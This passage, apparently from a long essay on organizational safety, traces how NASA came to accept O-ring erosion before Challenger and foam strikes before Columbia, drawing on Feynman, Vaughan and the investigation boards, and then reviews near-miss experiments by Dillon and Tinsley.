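Worse damage occurred on the seventeenth flight, in April 1985. When Thiokol opened one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, inspectors found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Gas had passed it and burned 0.032 inches into the secondary ring, the last barrier. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed. He and Thiokol concluded that the leak check, at 100 psi, had failed to reveal that the ring could not seal, and that checking at 200 psi would prevent a repeat.

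Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal block on flying with an unresolved problem, and then waived it for each of the next six flights. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur. Mulloy gave the Commission a weaker definition, which required only checking before each flight that the latest damage lay within the "experience base". The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, engineers should also have doubted it for the field joint. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak check. His reply addressed the risk of a faulty ring passing inspection but not whether anyone understood the erosion.

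Thiokol also tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In the booster, the secondary ring had only a fraction of a second to respond. On July 31, Thiokol seal specialist Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice president of engineering that if the nozzle joint's failure recurred in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether that joint held, and the crew could die.

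Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on August 19. They listed every case of erosion, recommended speeding up work on a new design, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to remove a sentence about the effect of low temperatures from the conclusions.

By the autumn, Mulloy was reporting burned rings to headquarters as "within experience base". The November flight damaged both nozzle joints, but headquarters heard that there had been no anomalies. Mulloy later explained that erosion no longer counted as an anomaly because NASA had accepted it and expected it. The term, which had once covered any departure from the design, now covered only damage worse than what had come before.

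In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although the team working on a fix had not finished. When the Commission asked Brian Russell why he had written the internal memo proposing the closure, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old problems off the list. On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger flew, staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

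### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected the air to be about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida, and recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

That limit was hard to defend because it was simply the temperature of the January 1985 flight, the coldest NASA had flown. That flight had suffered the worst soot of any, so the temperature was not known to be safe. Someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had soot past a primary ring. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight's soot was blacker and more extensive, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule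 on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, they argued that a primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

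Lund described another change of standard to the Rogers Commission. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its managers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, suggested to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that cold would make the seals fail, since five of Challenger's joints had not failed.

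NASA's associate administrator for space flight, the shuttle program manager, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

### What the temperature data could have shown

On the night of the teleconference, the managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The flights without damage were also relevant, and almost all of them had been warm. The counts below, taken from the Commission's flight-by-flight list, include erosion, soot or heating as damage and exclude the fourth flight, whose boosters sank.

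| Damage counted | Flights with joints at 63°F or below | Flights with joints at 66°F or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Field joints, only flights with the 200 psi leak check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field or nozzle joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

If temperature made no difference to the field joints, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

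(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) = 0.4 percent, or about 1 in 250

Leak-check pressure could have skewed the comparison, because all four cold flights came after NASA adopted the 200 psi check for field joints. Among only the flights with that check, the chance is still about 1 in 90. The engineers may also have lacked one of the cold results, since reviewers who met on January 13 did not yet have the boosters from the January 12 flight to inspect. Without that flight, the chance is about 1 in 77. These figures somewhat overstate the pattern, because they divide the flights at a temperature chosen after seeing the results. The pattern was also weaker with nozzle joints included. Even so, anyone could have done this calculation by hand during the call.

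In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, which a University of Waterloo course note uses to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, here temperature. From the 23 earlier flights with usable records, they estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2 percent. The 31°F estimate is much less certain than the 60°F one because it depends on the trend continuing for 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. It is also above the 11.7 percent ceiling that 24 clean flights implied, because that ceiling assumed another flight like the earlier ones.

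Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that the decision might have been different if Thiokol had presented the performance of all the O-rings. That is plausible, because Mulloy's main objection was that damage had occurred at both warm and cold temperatures, and the full data counter that objection. But the managers had accepted burned rings for two years by then, and learning that cold increased the risk of burning would not have shown them that burning could destroy the shuttle. A 13 percent risk would also have left up to an 87 percent chance of a safe return, after which the reviewers could have extended their experience base down to 31°F.

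### Feynman on how the standards loosened

NASA had evidence for judging between the engineers' estimate of 1 disaster in 100 flights and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed that the rate for mature designs might be lower, perhaps 1 in 50, and that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials answered that these figures came from unmanned rockets and that a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

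Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". They said this because gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius on the cold flight of January 1985, while in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Engineers use "a safety factor of three" for a structure that can carry three times its expected load without damage. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the design has failed.

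The mathematical model of O-ring erosion made officials more confident than they should have been. It used a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some data points were twice the curve's value while others were half of it. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore not have been surprising, even without the added uncertainty from unpredictable holes in the putty.

Feynman then found the same loosening of rules in the shuttle's main engines, which a different contractor built. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA had originally required two sample engines to run for twice that time without failure. The Federal Aviation Administration used the same rule for aircraft engines and counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. In the shuttle engines, the earliest blade crack appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the new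 limit for the blades. Officials defended the limit as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that time, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit.

But the two other turbines that had run that long had 17 cracked blades between them. The new limit also dropped the factor of two and allowed blades to run for as long as the engine in which the crack was found. That crack might have formed earlier, since inspectors had last seen those blades intact at 1,100 seconds. Officials also proposed counting only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that this definition might be reasonable if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. The evidence for slow growth was that three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken.

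Feynman found no such loosening in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version the way a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious, even though no flight had been at risk. The group had found only about six errors in the history of the shuttle program. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman urged NASA to keep them, since even a small change to one part of the software could cause errors in another.

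### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan divides the recurring sequence into five steps: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of the risk, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The events of early 1984 fit this sequence closely. Engineers found burned rings after the tenth flight, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Thiokol and Marshall then compared the predicted erosion with the laboratory test. Headquarters accepted the result in late March, and the shuttle flew on April 6.

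Vaughan argues that capable engineers kept accepting more damage partly because the warnings were mixed, weak or routine. The flight record contains examples of all three. Soot first got past a primary ring in August 1984, but the next two flights came back with no ring damage, so the signal was mixed and the problem seemed to come and go. The cold flight of January 1985 was a weak signal because engineers attributed it to freak weather. From then on, damage became routine, appearing on nine of the last ten flights before Challenger (Johnson's later list has all ten).

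The pattern of warnings was one of three causes. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls another the "culture of production". NASA depended on Congress for funding and had promised frequent flights, so concerns about cost and schedule became part of how its engineers and managers worked. They did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but they would not delay flights to fully investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. They felt they had done everything they could for safety because they had followed every required procedure. Thiokol's contract also favored cost and schedule, with a bonus of up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, and at most 1 percent for the company's safety record.

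Vaughan calls the remaining cause "structural secrecy": an organization's structure can keep its overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody hides anything. Senior officials at the flight readiness reviews relied on the project engineers for data and analysis. When the engineers judged erosion acceptable, their conclusion went up the hierarchy, and each level saw less of the evidence for it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests, while an outside safety panel inspected only occasionally. The reviews therefore tended to confirm the engineers' judgment instead of testing it.

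### Flawed decisions or accepted practice

The Rogers Commission put more of the blame on the decision-makers. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. It wrote that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, apparently because they "got away with it last time". This reading explains why the objections of January 27 went no further than Marshall, and why the launch constraint and its waivers never appeared in the briefing papers for senior officials.

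Defenders of the managers reply that the Commission judged them with hindsight. *The Challenger Accident* argues that Marshall's managers had studied the joint carefully and sincerely believed it was safe, so they could not have predicted the accident. Much of the testimony before the Commission supports this. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people in the program considered the boosters one of their least worrying parts. Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions because he expected the secondary ring to seal in the first moments after ignition. Managers who knew they were gravely endangering a crew would also have had little reason to write down the risk and present it at review after review. But the chapter relies heavily on what those managers said after the accident, when they had reputations to protect, and they could have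 been careless even if they sincerely believed the joint was safe.

Vaughan first suspected "amoral, calculating managers" but came to blame the organization's accepted practices, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). Her later view explains why engineers and managers at two organizations openly approved the same kind of damage for years, which the Commission's reading leaves puzzling. Feynman's findings about the engines support her view, because a different contractor and different engineers had loosened their rules in much the same way.

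Vaughan's account has weak points as well. Ray had objected to the joint since 1977, and Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, told colleagues in late 1985 that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. Some people who worked closely with the joint therefore did not see the damage as normal, and a theory about shared beliefs also has to explain why they lost. Vaughan attributes this partly to the pressure to keep flying, which meant that doubters needed firm data to stop a launch. She also writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem, but John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", and NASA's chief engineer said that he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup.

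The managers also did not follow every rule. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so. A 1983 change had cut back Marshall's reporting duties, but not for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

Vaughan's account is most convincing for the years up to 1984, when the engineers had a prediction and a test to support each decision, and the damage stayed within the prediction. It is less convincing after June 1985, because by then a primary ring had failed completely, erosion had far exceeded the supposed maximum, and tests had shown that cold rubber was slow to spring back. The people closest to the joint had good reason to stop and rethink, whatever their colleagues considered normal. Chris Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, said that "you never fly with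 a known problem". Two years after the accident, Mulloy described accepting the April 1985 damage as perhaps the fatal error in engineering judgment.

The two readings also lead to different remedies. If particular managers were at fault, NASA could solve much of the problem by replacing them and tightening its reporting rules. After the accident it tightened the rules, and the managers responsible for the flawed decisions transferred or retired early. If the fault lay in how the organization worked, their successors would probably make the same kind of mistake. Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

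## Columbia: how foam strikes came to be accepted

Seven astronauts died on February 1, 2003, when the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth. About 82 seconds after its launch on January 16, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. According to the official investigators' summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the foam breached the heat protection on the wing's front edge. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and by 2003 most NASA managers saw the damage as something to repair after landing.

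### A design rule that no flight met

The crew flew in the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle, which was attached to the side of the fuel tank during launch. The tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F. The manufacturer covered it with foam because thick ice would have formed on a bare tank and broken off during launch, but pieces of foam broke off too.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces how NASA responded to foam strikes. The original specifications did not allow the critical zone of the tank to shed any debris beyond what normal heating wore away. The orbiter's heat shield therefore had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. On the first flight, debris damaged the shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have had trouble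 clearing Columbia for launch if they had known this would happen.

Photographs exist for 79 of the shuttle's 113 missions, and they show foam coming off on 65 of those 79. For the other missions, the Board inferred foam loss from the marks on the orbiter. An average flight left 143 gouges in the tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Foam probably made most of the gouges, though ice and other debris made some.

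Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge of foam near the point where the front of the orbiter joined the tank. The ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA had missed two of the seven losses until the Board asked it to review its old images. If the rate was the same on the 41 flights without usable pictures, about four more losses went unseen. Columbia carried a camera that photographed the tank on 26 of its 28 missions, while Discovery had pictures from only 14 of 30. This difference may explain why five of the seven known losses were on Columbia, which at first looked like a trend that NASA should have spotted.

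### From safety issue to maintenance item

When NASA declared a problem an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to fix it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The grounds for closing foam anomalies became weaker over the years:

| Launch | Damage | What NASA did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece came off the ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter, with no mention of fixing the foam |
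| January 1990 | Five patches of foam came off, one reaching into the ramp | Drilled vent holes to release trapped gas |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off the ramp and caused the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tile | Called it "in-family" |
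| November 1997 | The orbiter took 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch | Called it "out-of-family" and tried fixes over nine flights |
| October 2002 | A 12-inch piece of the ramp hit a booster | Did not declare an anomaly |

NASA never stopped working on the foam, but its staff increasingly described strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that strikes affected how long it took to prepare the orbiter for its next flight. This description was incomplete, though workers did replace damaged tiles between flights. In early 1992, NASA for the first time launched a mission before closing the foam anomaly from the previous one.

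The clearest warning came in December 1988, although the debris was probably booster insulation rather than foam from the tank. Mission controllers had the crew of Atlantis inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm, and the commander thought the orbiter looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. The debris had knocked off a tile, exposing the orbiter's skin to the heat of re-entry. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie underneath, and the commander later told the Board that without it the heat might have burned through. NASA switched to a better booster material and closed the problem. Its investigators had also recommended that the program look for ways to eliminate debris or limit the damage it could do.

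NASA also had a more general estimate of the danger. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck calculated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about 1 flight in 1,000, and that debris accounted for about 40 percent of that risk. They found that 85 percent of the risk came from 15 percent of the tile area, so NASA could have concentrated on protecting that area. NASA praised the study, but the Board concluded that the agency had not made full use of it. The estimate covered only the tiles, not the panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam hit Columbia.

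### What "in-family" meant

NASA defined an in-family problem as one that it had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". An out-of-family problem was new to NASA or fell outside the expected range. The distinction can be useful because engineers who know a fault's cause and limits do not need to start the analysis again each time it appears.

With foam, however, NASA had met only the first of the three conditions. It had plenty of experience of strikes but did not understand why the foam came off. Tests after the accident showed that mechanisms NASA had long considered a main cause could not have operated in launch conditions. The definition also allowed the program to approve out-of-limits performance as in-family if it had happened before. A safe landing after one strike could therefore become grounds for accepting the next, as had happened with burned O-rings and the "experience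 base" before Challenger.

Even under the stricter label, the program compared a strike with past flights instead of the design rule. After the out-of-family damage of November 1997, engineers sanded and vented the foam until the shedding fell to what the program called an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level of earlier flights, all of which had broken the design rule.

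The labels also affected NASA's records. Its problem database included only foam strikes that NASA had declared in-flight anomalies, so anyone searching it for a trend would miss the strikes that managers had decided did not qualify.

### The October 2002 strike and the case for flying again

On October 7, 2002, during the launch of mission STS-112, a piece of the ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and gouged the insulation on a booster. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Program managers instead assigned an "action" asking the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix. The deadline was December 5, although the next mission, STS-113, was to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight as well.

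Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying at the STS-113 readiness review on October 31. He argued that in 112 flights, foam had never caused damage that threatened an orbiter's safety. He also said that experienced workers had applied the foam, that nobody had changed the ramp's design or the process, and that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. But the Board found that the design had changed. The other points, even where true, gave no reason to think that foam would stay on the next tank or do no harm if it came off.

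The 112 safe flights also made the evidence look stronger than it was. On most of them the ramp was not known to have lost any foam, so they gave little evidence about the damage a large piece could do. NASA knew of four ramp losses, all harmless. With only four harmless cases, the chance that the next loss would be disastrous could be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Adding the two losses NASA had missed lowers that limit only to 39 percent.

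NASA's headquarters safety office reported a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. The office had counted back only 61 flights, which left out three known losses. It had also treated the right ramp as equally likely to shed foam, though that ramp had never been seen to lose any. One loss among the 122 ramps on those flights gives a reliability of about 99 percent. The Board put the left ramp's reliability at about 90 percent.

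The reviewers rejected the claim that foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue" and called foam an "accepted risk" instead. NASA defined an accepted risk as one whose causes were understood and unlikely to recur, and foam met neither condition. Linda Ham, a shuttle manager who attended the review, wrote during Columbia's flight that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Neither she nor the program manager had questioned it at the review.

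Both were under pressure to keep launching. NASA had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would also have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit. Senior managers denied that the pressure was excessive, while many employees said they felt it. The Board believed the employees but wrote only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions about foam.

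STS-113 launched at night, and nobody could tell whether it had lost foam. The readiness review documents for Columbia do not mention the October strike, because it was classified as an "action", which program rules did not require reviewers to discuss.

### An analysis beyond the tested range

NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch. They could not see the damage because one camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Contractors' engineers still made good estimates of the foam's size and speed. A piece of 1,200 cubic inches moving at 700 feet per second would have weighed about 1.7 pounds and carried about 13,000 foot-pounds of energy, about two million times the original design limit. The foam hit at a shallow angle, however, and did not deliver all of its energy to the wing.

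The contractors classified the strike as out-of-family, and a group called the Debris Assessment Team formed to analyse it. The team used a formula named Crater to estimate how deeply debris would penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked the formula with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but this piece was about 400 times larger. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced group that had recently handed over the work.

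The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. The second reason was sound, but in relying on the first, the team assumed that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger, which nobody had tested.

For the reinforced carbon-carbon panels on the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at any angle above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. Foam is lighter than ice, so the engineers judged that the panel would survive. Some were uneasy, but nobody analysed the panels further. Many at NASA had long believed that foam could not damage the panels.

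### Three requests for photographs

Military cameras and satellites could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and NASA and contractor staff requested images through three routes. On January 17, the head of the photo group asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager, to look into getting them. On January 21, a contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, who headed the office for integrating the shuttle's systems. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed the request to his engineering managers, outside the mission's chain of command.

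Hale and Austin both contacted the military about the images. On January 22, Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for them. None of the managers did, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that even if they saw damage, they could do nothing about it. Managers also doubted the pictures would be good enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could produce.

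The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request. A contractor's manager said that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need", a term that most of the engineers could not define. To get the pictures, they had to show that the damage was serious, which they needed the pictures to do. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

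On January 24, so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. The team reported no safety-of-flight issue but stressed how uncertain its analysis was. An hour later, another manager gave Ham's team a spoken summary of the findings, without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

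NASA later worked out for the Board how it might have saved the crew. If a spacewalk had revealed the hole by January 20, workers could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the chemical that removed carbon dioxide from their air. The rescue would have required flawless preparations and exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam. NASA considered an improvised repair much less promising. On this timetable, the January 17 request for images mattered most, and by the time NASA cancelled the imaging on January 22, a rescue was already becoming doubtful.

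### Why the reforms of 1986 did not prevent it

NASA had carried out many of the Rogers Commission's recommendations. It redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters and brought astronauts into management. Vaughan adds that NASA set up systems to track anomalies over time and opened every level of the readiness reviews to engineers.

NASA did not give its safety office the independence the Commission had asked for. It created the office at headquarters but gave it no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere. Each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got most of its money from the programs it oversaw. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA never moved to central funding. By 2003, one safety official at the Johnson Space Center represented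 the center, the shuttle program and headquarters, so he was responsible for independently assessing his own work. When colleagues asked NASA's most senior safety official about photographing Columbia, he deferred to the shuttle's managers.

Other reforms eroded. The shuttle budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA cut the safety staff it had added after Challenger. From 1996 it handed much of the remaining safety work to a contractor, and it cut mandatory inspections by more than half. The space station brought back a tight schedule. Vaughan attributes much of this to the White House and Congress, which set NASA's budget and goals. The Rogers Commission had not held them responsible.

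The cuts became easier to defend as the shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew. Vaughan argues that this record revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle needing less oversight. But the record was still compatible with a risk of losing the crew as high as 1 in 30 per launch. In 1999, after several close calls, an independent team warned NASA that it was using past success to justify taking more risk. The reforms may also have been falsely reassuring, since many people at NASA believed that so many changes had made it a different agency.

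### How far the two accidents match

The Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the Challenger accident, and it described the history of foam strikes with Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance." In a synopsis reproduced by Spaceflight Now, it called management practices "as much a cause" of the Columbia accident as the foam. It compared the two accidents systematically and found that they differed little and that all three of Vaughan's causes were present in both.

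Vaughan worked on the Board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the Board used her book as its account of Challenger, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. However, the shifting labels and the case for flying STS-113 are in NASA's own documents, and they would support the comparison with Challenger even without her work.

One difference between Challenger and Columbia is how closely managers followed NASA's rules. Vaughan found that the Challenger managers' most controversial actions complied with those rules. In 2003, Columbia's managers made decisions through an informal chain of command, and Ham's team met only five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules required daily meetings.

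The hardware also failed in different ways. Engineers could measure the depth of O-ring erosion, compare it with a calculated maximum, and see the erosion exceed it. Foam damage depended on the size of the piece, its speed and where it landed, so a small hit on one flight revealed little about the next. Engineers had less of a steady worsening to notice, and less excuse for treating a run of lucky hits as a margin of safety.

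The greatest difference is that NASA could still act after the foam hit Columbia. Years of harmless strikes help explain why managers were so calm, but they do not fully explain why NASA never got the photographs. On January 22, Ham asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light ever to endanger an orbiter. Austin answered "NO" and listed the wing panels among the vulnerable areas. Managers therefore knew that a strike could be fatal, and the engineers who wanted pictures did not see this one as normal. The engineers did not get the pictures because a request went through the wrong channel, they were asked for proof they could not supply, and people believed, without checking, that nothing could save the crew.

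## Experiments and statistics on near misses and past success

The Challenger and Columbia investigations each began only because NASA had lost a shuttle and its crew. An agency that relaxed its standards for twenty years without hurting anyone would not get such an investigation. Hindsight can also bias an investigation, because someone who knows that a seal failed can easily pick out the memos about seals from the many about other worries that came to nothing.

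Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write that organizational factors play a role in almost all accidents. To judge how much those factors matter, we would also need to know how common they are in organizations that had no accident. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 organizations have relaxed their standards. If this made no difference to safety, investigators would still find relaxed standards in about 60 percent of the organizations that had disasters. If it doubled the risk of disaster from 1 percent to 2 percent, they would find relaxed standards in 12 of 16, or 75 percent, and the other 588 organizations that had relaxed their standards would have had no disaster. A handful of accident reports is too few to distinguish between these two cases.

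The charge that the shuttle investigations relied on hindsight can be answered with written records, which show that NASA's staff had relabeled burned seals and foam strikes before the accidents. Feynman's findings about the main engines also help, because the engines had not destroyed a shuttle, but he was still studying the same agency after a disaster. In experiments, researchers avoid this selection problem by deciding at random who hears about a near miss.

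### Judging a manager whose mission survived by luck

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had nearly failed but been saved by chance. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors. Both groups rated the manager whose mission nearly failed about the same as the successful one, and they gave lower ratings to the manager whose mission failed.

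Judging a manager by results can be reasonable, since outsiders rarely see everything that went into a decision. But these raters knew that the mission had nearly failed. If they were using results as evidence of good management, the near miss should have lowered their ratings of the manager.

Dillon and Tinsley also studied how people take risks themselves, not just how they rate a manager. They had people run a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to keep driving in conditions that could damage its wheels. Screenshots published with the paper show that in one of these experiments, everyone saw the same failure data, and the near-miss group read only one extra paragraph. The students' payoffs depended on the game. People who had read about a near miss chose the riskier option more often.

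Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from the risk a person feels. The participants already had the numbers, but the extra paragraph made the situation feel safer, so better numbers alone may not correct complacency.

### When a near miss should be reassuring

A critic could say that the near-miss group was reasoning well, because a rover that has come through rough conditions unharmed may be sturdier than the general failure data suggest. Whether this is right depends on what the group didn't know beforehand.

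Suppose an engineer thinks that a certain hazard arises on about 1 flight in 100 and, knowing nothing about how dangerous it is, gives it an even chance of destroying the vehicle. The risk per flight is then 0.5 percent. On the next flight the hazard arises and does no harm. With the uniform prior used earlier for clean runs, the chance that the hazard is fatal falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the engineer has also learned that the hazard may be more common than expected. If the estimate of 1 in 100 carried as much weight as 100 earlier flights, it rises to 2 in 101, and the risk per flight becomes

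(2/101) × (1/3) = 0.66 percent

The near miss should have made this engineer more worried, even though nothing bad happened. If the engineer had already known exactly how often the hazard arose, the near miss would have been reassuring, because the only news would have been that the vehicle survived it. If the engineer had also known exactly how likely the vehicle was to survive the hazard, the near miss would not have changed the engineer's estimate of the risk.

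Safety professionals and the people they lecture often differ in this way. A safety officer who knows that one near miss in 300 ends in an injury hears about another one and thinks of the injury. A worker who has never seen that ratio, and has watched fifty near misses end harmlessly, has some reason to think the danger is exaggerated. But fifty harmless cases are still compatible with an injury rate of about 6 percent, so they are much weaker evidence for that belief than they feel.

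Participants in the rover experiment could see the failure data. This makes the sturdy-rover argument much weaker there than in most real situations, though it doesn't completely rule it out.

### Hurricanes and the wording of a near miss

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied the same question with hurricanes, a danger that many people have lived with. People who learned of earlier storms that had spared a house by luck were less willing to buy flood insurance. In a second study, about evacuation, the near-miss information still had a strong effect when the stated probability of damage was varied.

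The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared near misses that people saw as disasters that did not occur with those they saw as disasters that almost happened. The first kind led to riskier choices, while the second countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard.

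In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Many real events can be described either way. If an oil well's last barrier stops a leak, one supervisor can report that the barriers worked and another that all but one failed. Both reports are accurate, but on this evidence a crew that reads the first report will take more risks.

The benefit of the second report is easy to overstate, because most of the contrast is between the two kinds of near miss. In the hurricane experiments, people who heard of a vulnerable near miss tended to be about as cautious as those who heard of none, so it seems to cancel false reassurance more than it creates extra vigilance. Dillon also believes that near misses change how bad people imagine the consequences would be, not how likely they think the event is. If so, repeating the odds to them will not help much.

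### What people do after a real storm

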